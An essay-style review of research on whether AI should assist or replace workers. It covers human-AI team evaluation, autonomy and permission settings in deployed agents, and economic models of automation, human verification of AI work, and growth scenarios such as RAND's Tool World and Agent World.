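One choice is how the person and the AI divide the work. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite an experiment in which people used a language model for creative writing. Non-experts produced work closer to the experts' standard when the model commented on their drafts. Experts' work got worse when the model wrote the main draft, because they stuck too closely to it. An interface can favour either arrangement without changing the underlying model.

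Another choice is how well the user can predict the tool's mistakes. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of insurance claims right, but a claims handler can see no pattern in its mistakes. A second system gets only 85% right, because it handles 95% of ordinary claims correctly but only 45% of those with foreign documents, which make up a fifth of the total. If a handler who gets 80% of the foreign claims right takes those over, the pair gets 92% of all claims right. With the first system, the handler doesn't know when to step in, so the pair stays at about 90%. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others that found a similar effect, where making an AI system more accurate when it works alone can make it a worse partner.

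Most benchmarks would rank the 90% system higher, because they score the AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to also report how well people perform with an AI system. They would keep the standard tests as a cheap first screen, then use simulated users to compare designs, and test with real people before release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably understate human bias and fatigue, and that real participants vary in how well they work with AI.

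The proposed first trial would use real bugs from open-source software projects. Some programmers would work alone and others with AI, either in real time or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also try to fix the bugs alone. Researchers would record how many bugs each group fixed, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after the session to see whether their own skills had improved.

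The proposal has no results yet, and good results would not guarantee anyone a job. If a programmer with AI fixes twice as many bugs and the number worth fixing stays the same, the firm needs half as many programmers. The comparison with AI working alone could also show managers where people add nothing. Still, such tests would give developers a reason to build systems that ask useful questions and admit uncertainty, behavior that today's benchmarks rarely reward.

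### Model, software or permission

Autonomy raises the same question about design and use. Some researchers treat it as a result of capability. According to *Defining AI Agents*, systems on one well-known scale reach higher levels of autonomy as they become more capable, and most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues, who describe five roles for the user of a single system, treat autonomy as a separate design choice. They also distinguish it from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally and which depends partly on the tools a system has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many powerful tools but keeps asking its user what to do has low autonomy and high agency.

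*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the intelligence. Software around it, called a harness, sets instructions and limits. Tools let the agent act, and the environment determines which files and systems it can reach. For example, if an employee asks an agent to submit travel receipts, the model reads them, but the agent can't file them without access to the expenses software. The harness can also require the agent to get the employee's confirmation before filing.

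Training affects how autonomously a model works. Anthropic puts its model, Claude, in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing to ask instead of assuming. In use, Claude checks in with people about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A deployer can tell a model to ask more often, but cannot be sure that it will recognise every situation where it should ask.

An agent's autonomy depends partly on the software that runs the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy by inspecting this code, without running the agent. That would make little sense if autonomy depended only on the model.

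Users can change how much an AI tool does without their approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks them to approve every action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, but that this freedom is growing. Between late September and early January, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product also contributed. This evidence covers only the most extreme uses of one product, and a long run is not necessarily risky, but it shows that autonomy can increase between model releases.

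ExxonMobil has given some systems less autonomy than it thinks they can handle. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two examples from their own company in *Separating Capability from Permission*. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They think it could do this without step-by-step supervision, but a person has to approve consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could do some tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only give advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in a well.

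The company can loosen or tighten these limits without rebuilding either system. Zheng and colleagues' examples show that a firm can set what a system is allowed to do separately from what it can do. They report no accident rates or productivity figures, so the examples don't show how this affects safety or productivity.

### What a deployer can undo

| Part of the system | Who usually controls it | Can a deployer reverse it? |
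|---|---|---|
| Model's abilities and habits | Developer | Mostly no, except by changing or retraining the model |
| Surrounding software | Developer or deployer | Yes, if the deployer can edit it |
| Tools and access | Deployer | Yes, for future actions |
| Permissions | Deployer or user | Yes, often in seconds |
| Actions already taken | Nobody | Only if the action itself is reversible |

Withdrawing an agent's permission to send payments does not recover the money it has already sent. Going back to human work can be slow if the firm has dismissed the people who did it, or if they are out of practice. Permissions are also as easy to loosen as to tighten. An assistant that asks before every step can become an unsupervised agent when a tired user clicks "always allow". Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval, and it now offers a mode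 in which they approve a whole plan at the start. This may focus their attention on the decisions that matter most, but they also approve fewer individual actions.

A law that regulates models therefore can't guarantee that AI will be assistive. It can require developers to test what their models can do, or to train them to stop and ask, but the same approved model might advise an accountant in one firm and replace one in another. A law that regulates uses can be more specific. It could, for example, require a person to approve large payments while letting software sort invoices alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly want the degree of autonomy to help determine where oversight is necessary. Laws on use are harder to enforce, however, because there are far more deployers than developers and settings are easy to change.

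Feng and colleagues propose something in between, a certificate in which an independent body describes how autonomously an agent behaves. The certificate would cover both the model and its software, but it would be out of date as soon as someone changed the software or gave the agent more freedom than the body had assessed.

Rules about models matter more for loss of control than for jobs. An employer who turns an assistant into a replacement is using it as the seller allows, and no test of the model could have ruled that out. But loss of control requires a system with dangerous abilities, which a developer can test for before release. Such testing is especially important when the developer publishes the model's parameters, because users can then write their own software around the model and remove every request for human approval.

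## Economic models of the choice between assisting and replacing workers

If the same AI system can either help a worker or do the whole job, an employer has to choose. Economists have modelled this choice and how output and pay change when a law or a technical limit removes one of the options. The results of most of these models depend mainly on one or two assumptions.

### AI that may only give advice

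*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) compares an economy where AI can work alone with one where it can only advise. People in the model differ only in knowledge, measured as the share of problems they can solve. Each solved problem produces one unit of output. Less knowledgeable people handle routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to an expert. Each request takes a fixed amount of the expert's time, *h*, whether or not the expert knows the answer.

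An expert can therefore support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers with knowledge *z*. If *h* is one half and the workers solve 60% of problems themselves, one expert can support five workers. This arrangement spares experts routine work so they can apply their knowledge to the problems workers can't solve.

In one model, AI adds a large number of agents with identical knowledge. Autonomous agents can do routine work or give advice, while advice-only agents can answer a worker's questions but can't take on a problem themselves. In both cases, computing power is so abundant that there are more agents than people can use.

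Autonomous AI produces more because agents that nobody needs as helpers can solve problems alone, while surplus advice-only agents sit idle. If an agent could have solved 85% of problems, leaving it idle wastes 0.85 units of output.

Advice is also free when some agents are idle, which helps the least knowledgeable workers. An autonomous agent rents for 0.85, because that is what it could produce alone. With *h* at one half, it can support two workers who know nothing. Each worker produces 0.85 with its help but pays half its rent, keeping about 0.43. An advice-only agent has no other use, so its rent falls to zero and the worker keeps the full 0.85. Experts do better with autonomous AI, which gives them a cheap workforce to support, whereas advice-only AI does no routine work and competes with them as an adviser.

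The table gives the incomes the model implies in one of the cases Ide and Talamàs plot, where *h* is one half, the AI solves 85% of problems, and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| | No AI | Advice-only AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

Advice-only AI cuts the ratio between top and bottom incomes from 4.4 to about 1.5, and autonomous AI raises it slightly, to 4.7.

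The results depend on how capable the AI is. Autonomous AI that knows no more than an ordinary worker can leave the least knowledgeable people worse off than without AI, because it competes with them for routine work and the best experts switch to supporting the AI. Advice-only AI goes unused if it is too weak, and in the case above it would have to solve more than 36% of problems to be worth consulting. If autonomous AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people are worse off.

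The most important assumption is that there is always more work than people and machines together can do, so surplus agents have something useful to do and everyone stays employed. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with so much computing power that work runs out. In that case, the only people who still have work are those who can solve problems the AI can't.

A government that limited AI's autonomy would thus get more equal pay but lower output. Ide and Talamàs don't estimate how much lower. The government could in principle allow autonomous AI and tax the winners to compensate the losers, though Brynjolfsson's Turing trap is a reason to doubt that the compensation would last. The model also takes the amount of computing power as given. Under the advice-only rule, the owners of computing power earn nothing, so in reality they would have little reason to build more. The comparison leaves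 out safety because neither kind of AI in the model can cause harm.

### When better AI lowers pay

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) present a related model in which AI is better than people at some things and worse at others. Treating a patient, for instance, requires both a correct diagnosis and good communication. In the model, total pay rises when AI improves at what it already does better than people, and falls when it improves at what it does worse.

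Suppose a nurse can handle the communication in 90% of cases but the diagnosis in only 40%, while an AI system can handle 20% and 90%. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the AI alone succeeds in 18% of cases and the pair in 81%. If the AI's communication then improves to 80%, it succeeds alone in 72% of cases, but the pair still succeeds in 81% because the nurse was already better at communicating. If each request for help takes half a unit of the nurse's time, the nurse can now support about seven AI agents instead of two or three, and output per nurse nearly triples. But the nurse's pay falls from 1.54 to 0.64, because the agents can do almost as well without help and therefore cost more to rent.

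Workers in this model usually prefer cheap AI that can't do the work alone and is strong where they are weak, while the owners of the machines prefer AI that is good at everything. This conflict depends on people having a real strength to contribute. If they are weak enough in every respect, workers are also best off with the most capable AI possible.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that people can keep jobs even where AI is more productive at every task, because firms compare costs. Suppose an AI agent writes reports ten times as fast as a person and negotiates contracts twice as fast, but costs three times as much per hour. The firm will use the agent for reports and the person for negotiation. If the agent's hourly price falls below twice the person's wage, the person loses the negotiation work too, unless the wage also falls. The cost difference protects employment only as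 long as machine time is expensive enough, and it doesn't guarantee good pay.

### The rising cost of accuracy

Firms can also automate part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to build and leaves the rest of the work to people. Their main formula for the cost of a task is

*C* = [*δ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *δ*)] × *wτY* + *K*

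Here *wτY*, the wage times the time per decision times the number of decisions, is the cost of doing the task with people alone. *δ* is the share of that time that AI could technically take over, and *r* is the fraction of this share that the chosen system actually saves. *K* is the cost of building and running the system. More accuracy raises both *r* and *K*, but *K* rises ever more steeply because each further improvement takes disproportionately more data and computing power.

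To calculate *r*, Li and colleagues measure the uncertainty the AI removes as a fraction of what a person doing the task would normally remove. For example, a worker needs three yes-or-no questions to sort an item into one of eight equally likely categories. An AI system that narrows the choice to two categories leaves one question, so it saves two-thirds of the work.

Suppose a hypothetical firm spends $100,000 a year in wages on a task, with 60% of the time going to inspecting images. A $10,000 system that saves 70% of the inspection time lowers the total cost to $68,000. A $40,000 system that saves all of it lowers the total only to $80,000, so the firm chooses partial automation. If ten such firms share the cost of either system, the total per firm is $59,000 with partial automation and $44,000 with full automation, so they choose full automation.

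The estimates show the same reversal from mostly partial to mostly full automation. Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks, using wage data, a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations, and experiments with an image-recognition model. When each firm has to build its own systems, automation is cost-effective for work that earns 10.8% of the wages for visual work AI could technically do, with partial automation making up 8.4 percentage points and full automation 2.4. When the whole economy shares each system, the total rises to 99.6%, with full automation at 95.8%.

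Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often a lasting outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where firms bear development costs alone. Many firms now rent the same general-purpose models, which is closer to sharing those costs, although they may still have to pay to adapt a model to their own work.

Task complexity is a better reason for people to stay involved. In the model, even when firms in the same industry share systems, AI takes over about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all through full automation. For zoologists, who may have to tell some 250 species apart, it takes over about 6%, all through partial automation.

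The model counts savings on wages but not the value of exceeding human accuracy. It sets the required accuracy at the level workers typically reach now, and leaves to future work the settings where errors have different costs. Yet the cost of errors often determines whether a firm keeps a person involved.

### When checking stops paying

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) adds a case between Ide and Talamàs's two extremes, in which an AI agent writes the code while a programmer decides what it should do and checks the result. Whether a firm keeps paying for that check depends on how often the agent succeeds.

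The following numbers are purely illustrative. Doing a task by hand costs $100. AI does it for $2, and having a person check the result costs $20. If the check catches a failure, redoing the task costs $100. A failure that nobody catches costs the firm $500. If the AI succeeds with probability *p* and the check catches every failure, the expected costs are:

- checked AI work: 22 + 100(1 − *p*)
- unchecked AI work: 2 + 500(1 − *p*)

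| AI's success rate | By hand | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | $102 | $402 |
| 80% | $100 | $42 | $102 |
| 95% | $100 | $27 | $27 |
| 99% | $100 | $23 | $7 |

If AI's success rate is below 22%, the firm is better off doing the task by hand. From 22% to 95%, it should use AI and check the work. Above 95%, checking costs more than it saves, because each check costs $20, each caught failure saves $400, and fewer than one check in 20 catches a failure.

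Studies show that human supervisors miss some failures. If a checker catches only half of them, checking is no longer worth its cost once the success rate reaches 90%. Careless checking therefore gives a firm a reason to drop checks sooner, even though a more careful check at the same price would still be worthwhile.

This calculation leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose every uncaught failure costs people outside the firm $1,500, and the firm never pays for it. If we count everyone's losses, checking is worthwhile until the AI succeeds about 98.9% of the time. At a success rate of 97%, the firm saves $8 per task by not checking, while outsiders lose $45 on average. Making the firm liable would close this gap for ordinary damage, but it would work much less well for a catastrophe, because no firm could pay for one.

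*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) studies a more general version, in which a worker decides both whether to delegate a task and how thoroughly to check the result. Catching obvious errors takes little effort, but a deeper check might mean redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. The paper shows that a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly switch the best choice between doing the task by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without any. A modest improvement in AI could therefore suddenly end human oversight of a task. The worker and the employer may also prefer different choices, since the worker does the checking and the employer may bear the consequences of mistakes.

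### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem of checking to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes it cheap to produce work, people's capacity to verify it becomes what limits growth. In their model the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying it is

*wt*/*S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for a mistake to show, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to reveal itself, and somebody has to answer for the outcome in the meantime.

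In the model by Catalini and colleagues, a task is safe to automate if AI does it for less than a person's wage and verification costs less than the firm's budget for it. They call tasks that meet only the first condition the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms can profit from automating these tasks without verification, because others bear part of the resulting harm. More computing power moves more tasks into this zone, unless verification also gets cheaper.

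Automation may also make verification more expensive. People gain the experience to check work largely by doing it, so a law firm that automates its junior lawyers' work may later lack senior lawyers who can spot a bad contract. In Catalini and colleagues' model, halving practice time eventually halves people's experience, which doubles the cost of verification if wages don't change. They propose practice on simulated cases to replace the lost experience, better records to reveal mistakes sooner, and liability rules that make firms pay for harm.

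Another option is to have AI check AI. Suppose an AI system fails on 5% of tasks and the AI that checks it misses 10% of failures. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the failures, failures on 0.5% of tasks go undetected. But if the two systems share blind spots, nearly all of the 5% might go undetected. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checks can lower the measured cost of verification while creating false confidence.

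Their result depends on the assumption that computing power grows much faster than people's ability to verify. This is partly true by definition, because once software can perform a check, such as running a standard test on a program, they count it as machine work. Verification then includes only the work that still needs a person, and the amount will vary by field and may shrink. Their production formula also gives unverified work no productive value, even when it is correct. In the checking example, a firm with AI that succeeds 99% of the time gains from leaving its work unchecked, and so does society if failures do little harm to others.

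### When firms shrink each other's market

A firm that replaces its workers also affects the other firms where those workers were customers. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a local economy of service firms that rent AI by usage. Each firm can keep its full team and use AI to help them, or replace part of the team with AI. Renting AI costs little when business is slow, but the firm must pay its team regardless.

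The firm's gain from keeping its team is

*κM* − *dℓw*

*M* is the size of the market. *κ* is how much more the firm earns per unit of that market with a full team than with automation, perhaps because people can tailor the service to each customer. Keeping the full team costs the firm the pay that automation would have saved. *d* is the share of the team that AI would replace, *ℓ* is the size of the full team and *w* is the wage.

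With *κ* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5 and *ℓ* = *w* = 1, a firm's gain from keeping its team is 0.2*M* − 0.5, which is positive when *M* exceeds 2.5. Suppose customers with other income contribute 1.9 to the market and workers spend 80% of their wages in it. If every firm keeps its team, the market is 2.7 and each firm gains 0.04 by keeping its own. If every firm automates, payroll halves, the market shrinks to 2.3, and a firm that rebuilt its team would lose 0.04. Both outcomes are stable because no firm can do better by acting differently from the rest.

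The outcome depends on where the economy starts and what firms expect. A firm may dismiss workers because it expects others to do so, which helps make that expectation come true. With wages fixed, as in this example, every firm earns more when all of them keep their teams. A temporary subsidy could move the economy to that outcome. In the example, a payment of just over 0.04 per firm would make it worthwhile to rebuild a team, and the government could stop paying once more than half of the firms had done so. If firms were pessimistic about what others would do, the government would have to keep paying for longer.

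The result holds only if *κ* is positive, meaning that a full team earns more from each extra customer than automation does. Better autonomous AI reduces *κ*. If *κ* falls from 0.2 to 0.18, keeping the team is more profitable only in a market larger than about 2.78. The market is at most 2.7, so every firm automates. The result also requires that lost wages reduce local spending enough. If dismissed workers quickly find other local jobs, or wages fall far enough to make teams cheap again, the two stable outcomes can merge into one.

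Even where these conditions hold, the range in which both outcomes are stable is narrow. In Banerjee and Wang's central illustration, with fixed wages, it covers only cases where automation would replace between about 36% and 39% of the team. Below that range, all firms keep their teams, and above it, they all automate. Flexible wages narrow the range further. These numbers are based on official sales and payroll data and assumed profit margins, so they show roughly how the model behaves and are not a forecast.

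*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a bleaker result without needing two stable outcomes. Suppose automating one more job saves a firm $15,000 but costs ten firms, including that one, a total of $20,000 in lost business. The firm bears only $2,000 of that loss, so it gains $13,000 by automating, while the ten firms together lose $5,000. In the model, this leads firms to automate until both workers and owners are worse off than if firms had coordinated, and the excess automation grows with the number of firms. A temporary subsidy would not solve this, because each firm would want to automate again as soon as the payments stopped. Correcting it would take a lasting tax on automation or something equivalent.

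## Estimates of how much value depends on unsupervised operation

Ide and Talamàs's model implies that an economy produces less when AI is limited to advising, but it doesn't estimate how much less. Economists' estimates of AI's gains vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by as much as 18% a year.

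Some of that gap exists because the estimates measure different things. AI can explain a tax rule to an accountant (assistive use), prepare a whole tax return that the accountant then checks (delegation with review), or prepare and file thousands of returns that nobody reads. All three uses have value, but only the last requires AI to operate unsupervised.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, makes the most direct comparison. It describes two scenarios that start from the same economy in 2025 and run to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can run as many copies as their computers allow.

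Output in Agent World is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × [*A* × (*L* + *ωN*)]^0.65

*K* is the stock of buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of *ω* people. If an economy with 100 workers adds 100 agents that each do the work of three people, its effective labour force quadruples and output rises to about 2.5 times its previous level, even without new factories or inventions. In Tool World *N* is zero, so the labour force grows only as fast as the population.

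The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys. The price of hardware falls by 15% a year, to about 4% of its 2025 level by 2045. After a "takeoff" date, cheaper computing also lets the number of agents grow faster than the amount of hardware.

Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive, but they start out as only 0.5% of the workforce. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves.

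Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI inputs, so Sytsma used Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Agents that one unit of computing power supports | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Ordinary workers that one agent equals | 1 to 10 |
| Human researchers that one agent equals | 1 to 20 |
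| Boost that AI tools give a human researcher | 10% to 90% |
| Earliest year in which agents can replicate themselves | 2026 to 2030 |

Only the ranges for the boost to researchers and for hardware investment have even limited evidence behind them. Sytsma calls the other ranges highly speculative, and the one for the takeoff date "pure speculation".

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
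| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World each year and ends up with an economy about 3.6 times as large. A minority of runs with explosive growth raise these averages. In some of them, Agent World grows more than 10 points faster every year. In 2% of all runs, it grows slightly more slowly than Tool World. The median gap is smaller, at 2.6 points, but over 20 years it still makes Agent World's economy about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's.

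Sytsma presents the Agent World results as an upper bound. They assume that highly capable agents are safe and aligned, meaning they reliably pursue what people want. No agent in the model causes an accident, and no government has to shut any down. The model also leaves out unemployment and explicit limits on energy, and it treats agents as perfect substitutes for people. If some work still needs a person, the human workforce limits growth in Agent World too.

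### What the comparison leaves out

Tools could, however, achieve more than they do in Tool World, where they only speed up research. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, AI suggestions helped support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour, but that gain would add nothing to output in Tool World. If tools gradually made the whole economy 15% more productive by 2045, they would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, more than three times what AI adds in Tool World.

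The two worlds differ in AI capability as well as supervision. Agent World has AI that matches or exceeds people at everything, while Tool World has narrow, specialised systems. The simulations include no intermediate case, such as an economy in which highly capable agents do most of the work and people approve the results. The 3.8 points therefore combine the value of far more capable AI with the value of letting it work alone, and the simulations can't separate the two.

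The input that best predicts the gap between agents and tools is the number of agents that a unit of computing power supports. Investment in hardware and the agents' research ability also matter a lot. Sytsma found this by training a statistical model to predict the gap from the inputs, then shuffling one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Agents fall behind tools only when they are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

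This makes the result depend heavily on a number that nobody can yet measure. Measured against Sytsma's benchmark, an estimate of the human brain's computing power, even the cheapest agents in the simulations need about 400 times as much computation as a person's brain over a working day. Agents could therefore be much cheaper than in any of the simulations. The results are an upper bound because they leave out accidents and friction, even though not every input is set at its most favourable value.

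In Sytsma's simulations, growth improves only slightly when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they make up 90% or more, Sytsma variously gives the growth advantage in 2045 as over 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption might capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the runs with the most AI researchers also have cheap, plentiful agents, so they don't show that a country could reach such growth just by automating its last human research jobs.

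Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for its lower output, depending on the attitude to risk. This is less than the output gap in 2045 might suggest, because the gap takes years to develop and the calculation discounts the future by 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for 21 cents. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. Sytsma considers the first range a fairly low bar, given that this safety might include avoiding human extinction.

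### The cap on human time

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a simpler argument for autonomy, without a simulation, by comparing two ways to clean a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean faster but still has to be there. A robot can work alone, so a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues argue that the same applies to virtually every job, and that human effort limits what any tool can achieve.

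If people must still supply a share *s* of the hours that a job used to take, output per hour of human work can rise to at most 1/*s* times its original level, however fast the machines are. The limit is five times at 20% of the original hours, twenty times at 5%, and a hundred times at 1%, and there is no such limit when the work needs no human time.

These limits leave room for fast growth for at least a few decades. Output per hour would have to grow by 8.4% a year to rise fivefold in 20 years, and by 16% a year to rise twentyfold. Median growth in Agent World is 4.6% a year, enough to make the economy about 2.5 times as large by 2045. An economy that still needed people for 20% of the original hours could, in principle, grow that fast until then. The cap therefore rules out the runs with explosive growth, but it doesn't explain why a typical Agent World should grow faster than a world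 with good tools.

Reaching the limit would be hard, however, because it requires savings in every kind of work. If AI cut human hours by 80% in half of the economy's work and by nothing in the other half, people would still supply 60% of the original hours. Output per hour could then rise to only 1.67 times its original level, as long as the economy needed both kinds of work in the same proportions. Hands-on nursing, such as washing and lifting patients, could limit the average gain in this way even if AI transformed all office work.

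The cap also applies to human time, not directly to human authority. Suppose one supervisor watches twenty cleaning robots, each doing the work of one cleaner. People then supply 5% of the original hours, and the supervisor can still stop any robot. But each robot gets three minutes of attention an hour, which may be enough for vacuuming but far too little for checking a legal contract. Whether people can stay in charge at such ratios depends on how well they supervise.

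### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues go further and claim that full automation will happen whatever anyone decides. They argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States did with nuclear power, but countries build technologies that offer a large and unique advantage, such as nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues put AI that replaces workers in this second group, and conclude that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

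They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago has an interest in the opposite conclusion because he co-founded Workshop Labs to build AI for individual users.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes the view that technology's course is predetermined, which he names after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. His main example is renewable energy. It was once much more expensive than fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported it until it could compete. Drago thinks AI that helps workers could follow the same path. Few researchers can advance the field, so their choices of what to work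 on matter, and people who fear replacement will pay for tools that keep them employable. Those tools would have more customers than systems that replace whole jobs, so their makers could learn and improve faster.

Renewable energy shows that deliberate support can change which technology wins, but it fits Barnett and colleagues' theory better than Drago acknowledges. Solar panels can replace coal plants because both produce electricity. An AI assistant that takes up a person's day is not a close substitute for a system that doesn't need that person's time. Drago concedes that assistive AI may not remain competitive at every task, and that its market would shrink if automation took away its customers' incomes. His programme also includes agents that carry out tasks and trade for individual people, which would change who benefits from autonomous AI more than how autonomous it is.

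Barnett and colleagues' argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion. The fact that two people invented the telephone on the same day is little evidence about whether a government can restrict telephones. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation can delay a technology, and they consider human cloning too recent to test their theory. Their prediction may be right in the long run, but they give no date, and a twenty-year delay would matter a great deal to workers and to researchers trying to make agents safe. The limit on human time gives firms a strong reason to remove people from the work, but it doesn't establish that every firm or country will be free to do so.

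### Why some economists expect much less

The low estimates come from a formula that multiplies four numbers. In his 2024 paper, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, that firms would profit from using it in 23% of those tasks, that it would cut costs there by 27%, and that labour accounted for 53.5% of those tasks' value. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares this with Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate from the same year, which used the same formula. They assumed 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% respectively, and got 6.8%. No single assumption accounts for the tenfold difference.

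Acemoglu revisited his forecast in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that appears in Chinese as 虎嗅's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He had expected that by the end of this decade AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of US work. Because electricity and computers spread slowly, he thought firms would automate only a quarter of these tasks within ten years, or 5% of all work. He expected this to raise GDP by about 1.5%.

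He now says that AI models have improved much faster than he and many others expected, but he still sees few applications that firms can easily adopt on a large scale. He compares AI with speech recognition, where Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already about 95% accurate in 1997. Over the next two decades, he argues, ordinary users gained little from better technology, partly because the company that bought Dragon soon went bankrupt. The example shows that a technical advance can go to waste, but one unlucky product is weak evidence about a technology that many companies are competing to sell.

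The 2024 figure is best treated as a leading economist's expectation before the recent advances. If AI could affect half of GDP and his other inputs stayed the same, the gain would rise only modestly, from 0.66% to about 1.7%. A large gain would also require more firms to adopt AI and to save more when they do. More capable AI would probably increase both, but each is a separate input in the formula and has to be raised separately.

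The formula also doesn't specify who checks the work. A cost saving of 27% is much less than a firm could save by removing the person, assuming the computing is cheap, so Acemoglu's estimate seems to describe mostly assistance and partial automation. The estimate also leaves out the main source of growth in Agent World, AI that does research and increases its own numbers. Acemoglu disagrees with the high estimates partly over whether such AI will exist soon. He told Fortune that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence.

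### Scenarios, forecasts and records of use

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how different levels of AI would affect the US economy by 2030. The model comes from Anthropic, which sells AI. In the "modest" scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks and GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the "substantial" scenario, it does 12% and GDP is 8.3% higher. In the "extreme" scenario, it does nearly a third, GDP is 32% higher and unemployment reaches almost 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

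The large gains come mostly from AI that replaces workers. i-SCOOP reports that in the substantial scenario AI can do half of all knowledge work, most of it autonomously, although people still do most of that work because firms adopt AI slowly. In the extreme scenario AI can do nearly all knowledge work by itself. As with RAND's two worlds, capability, adoption and autonomy all rise together, so the scenarios don't isolate the value of removing human review. They also aren't forecasts, because Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs to illustrate a range.

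People who make forecasts expect something nearer the lower end. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%, compared with standard medium-run and long-run forecasts of 2.0% and 1.7%. Most of the disagreement among experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI progress would leave most of it unresolved.

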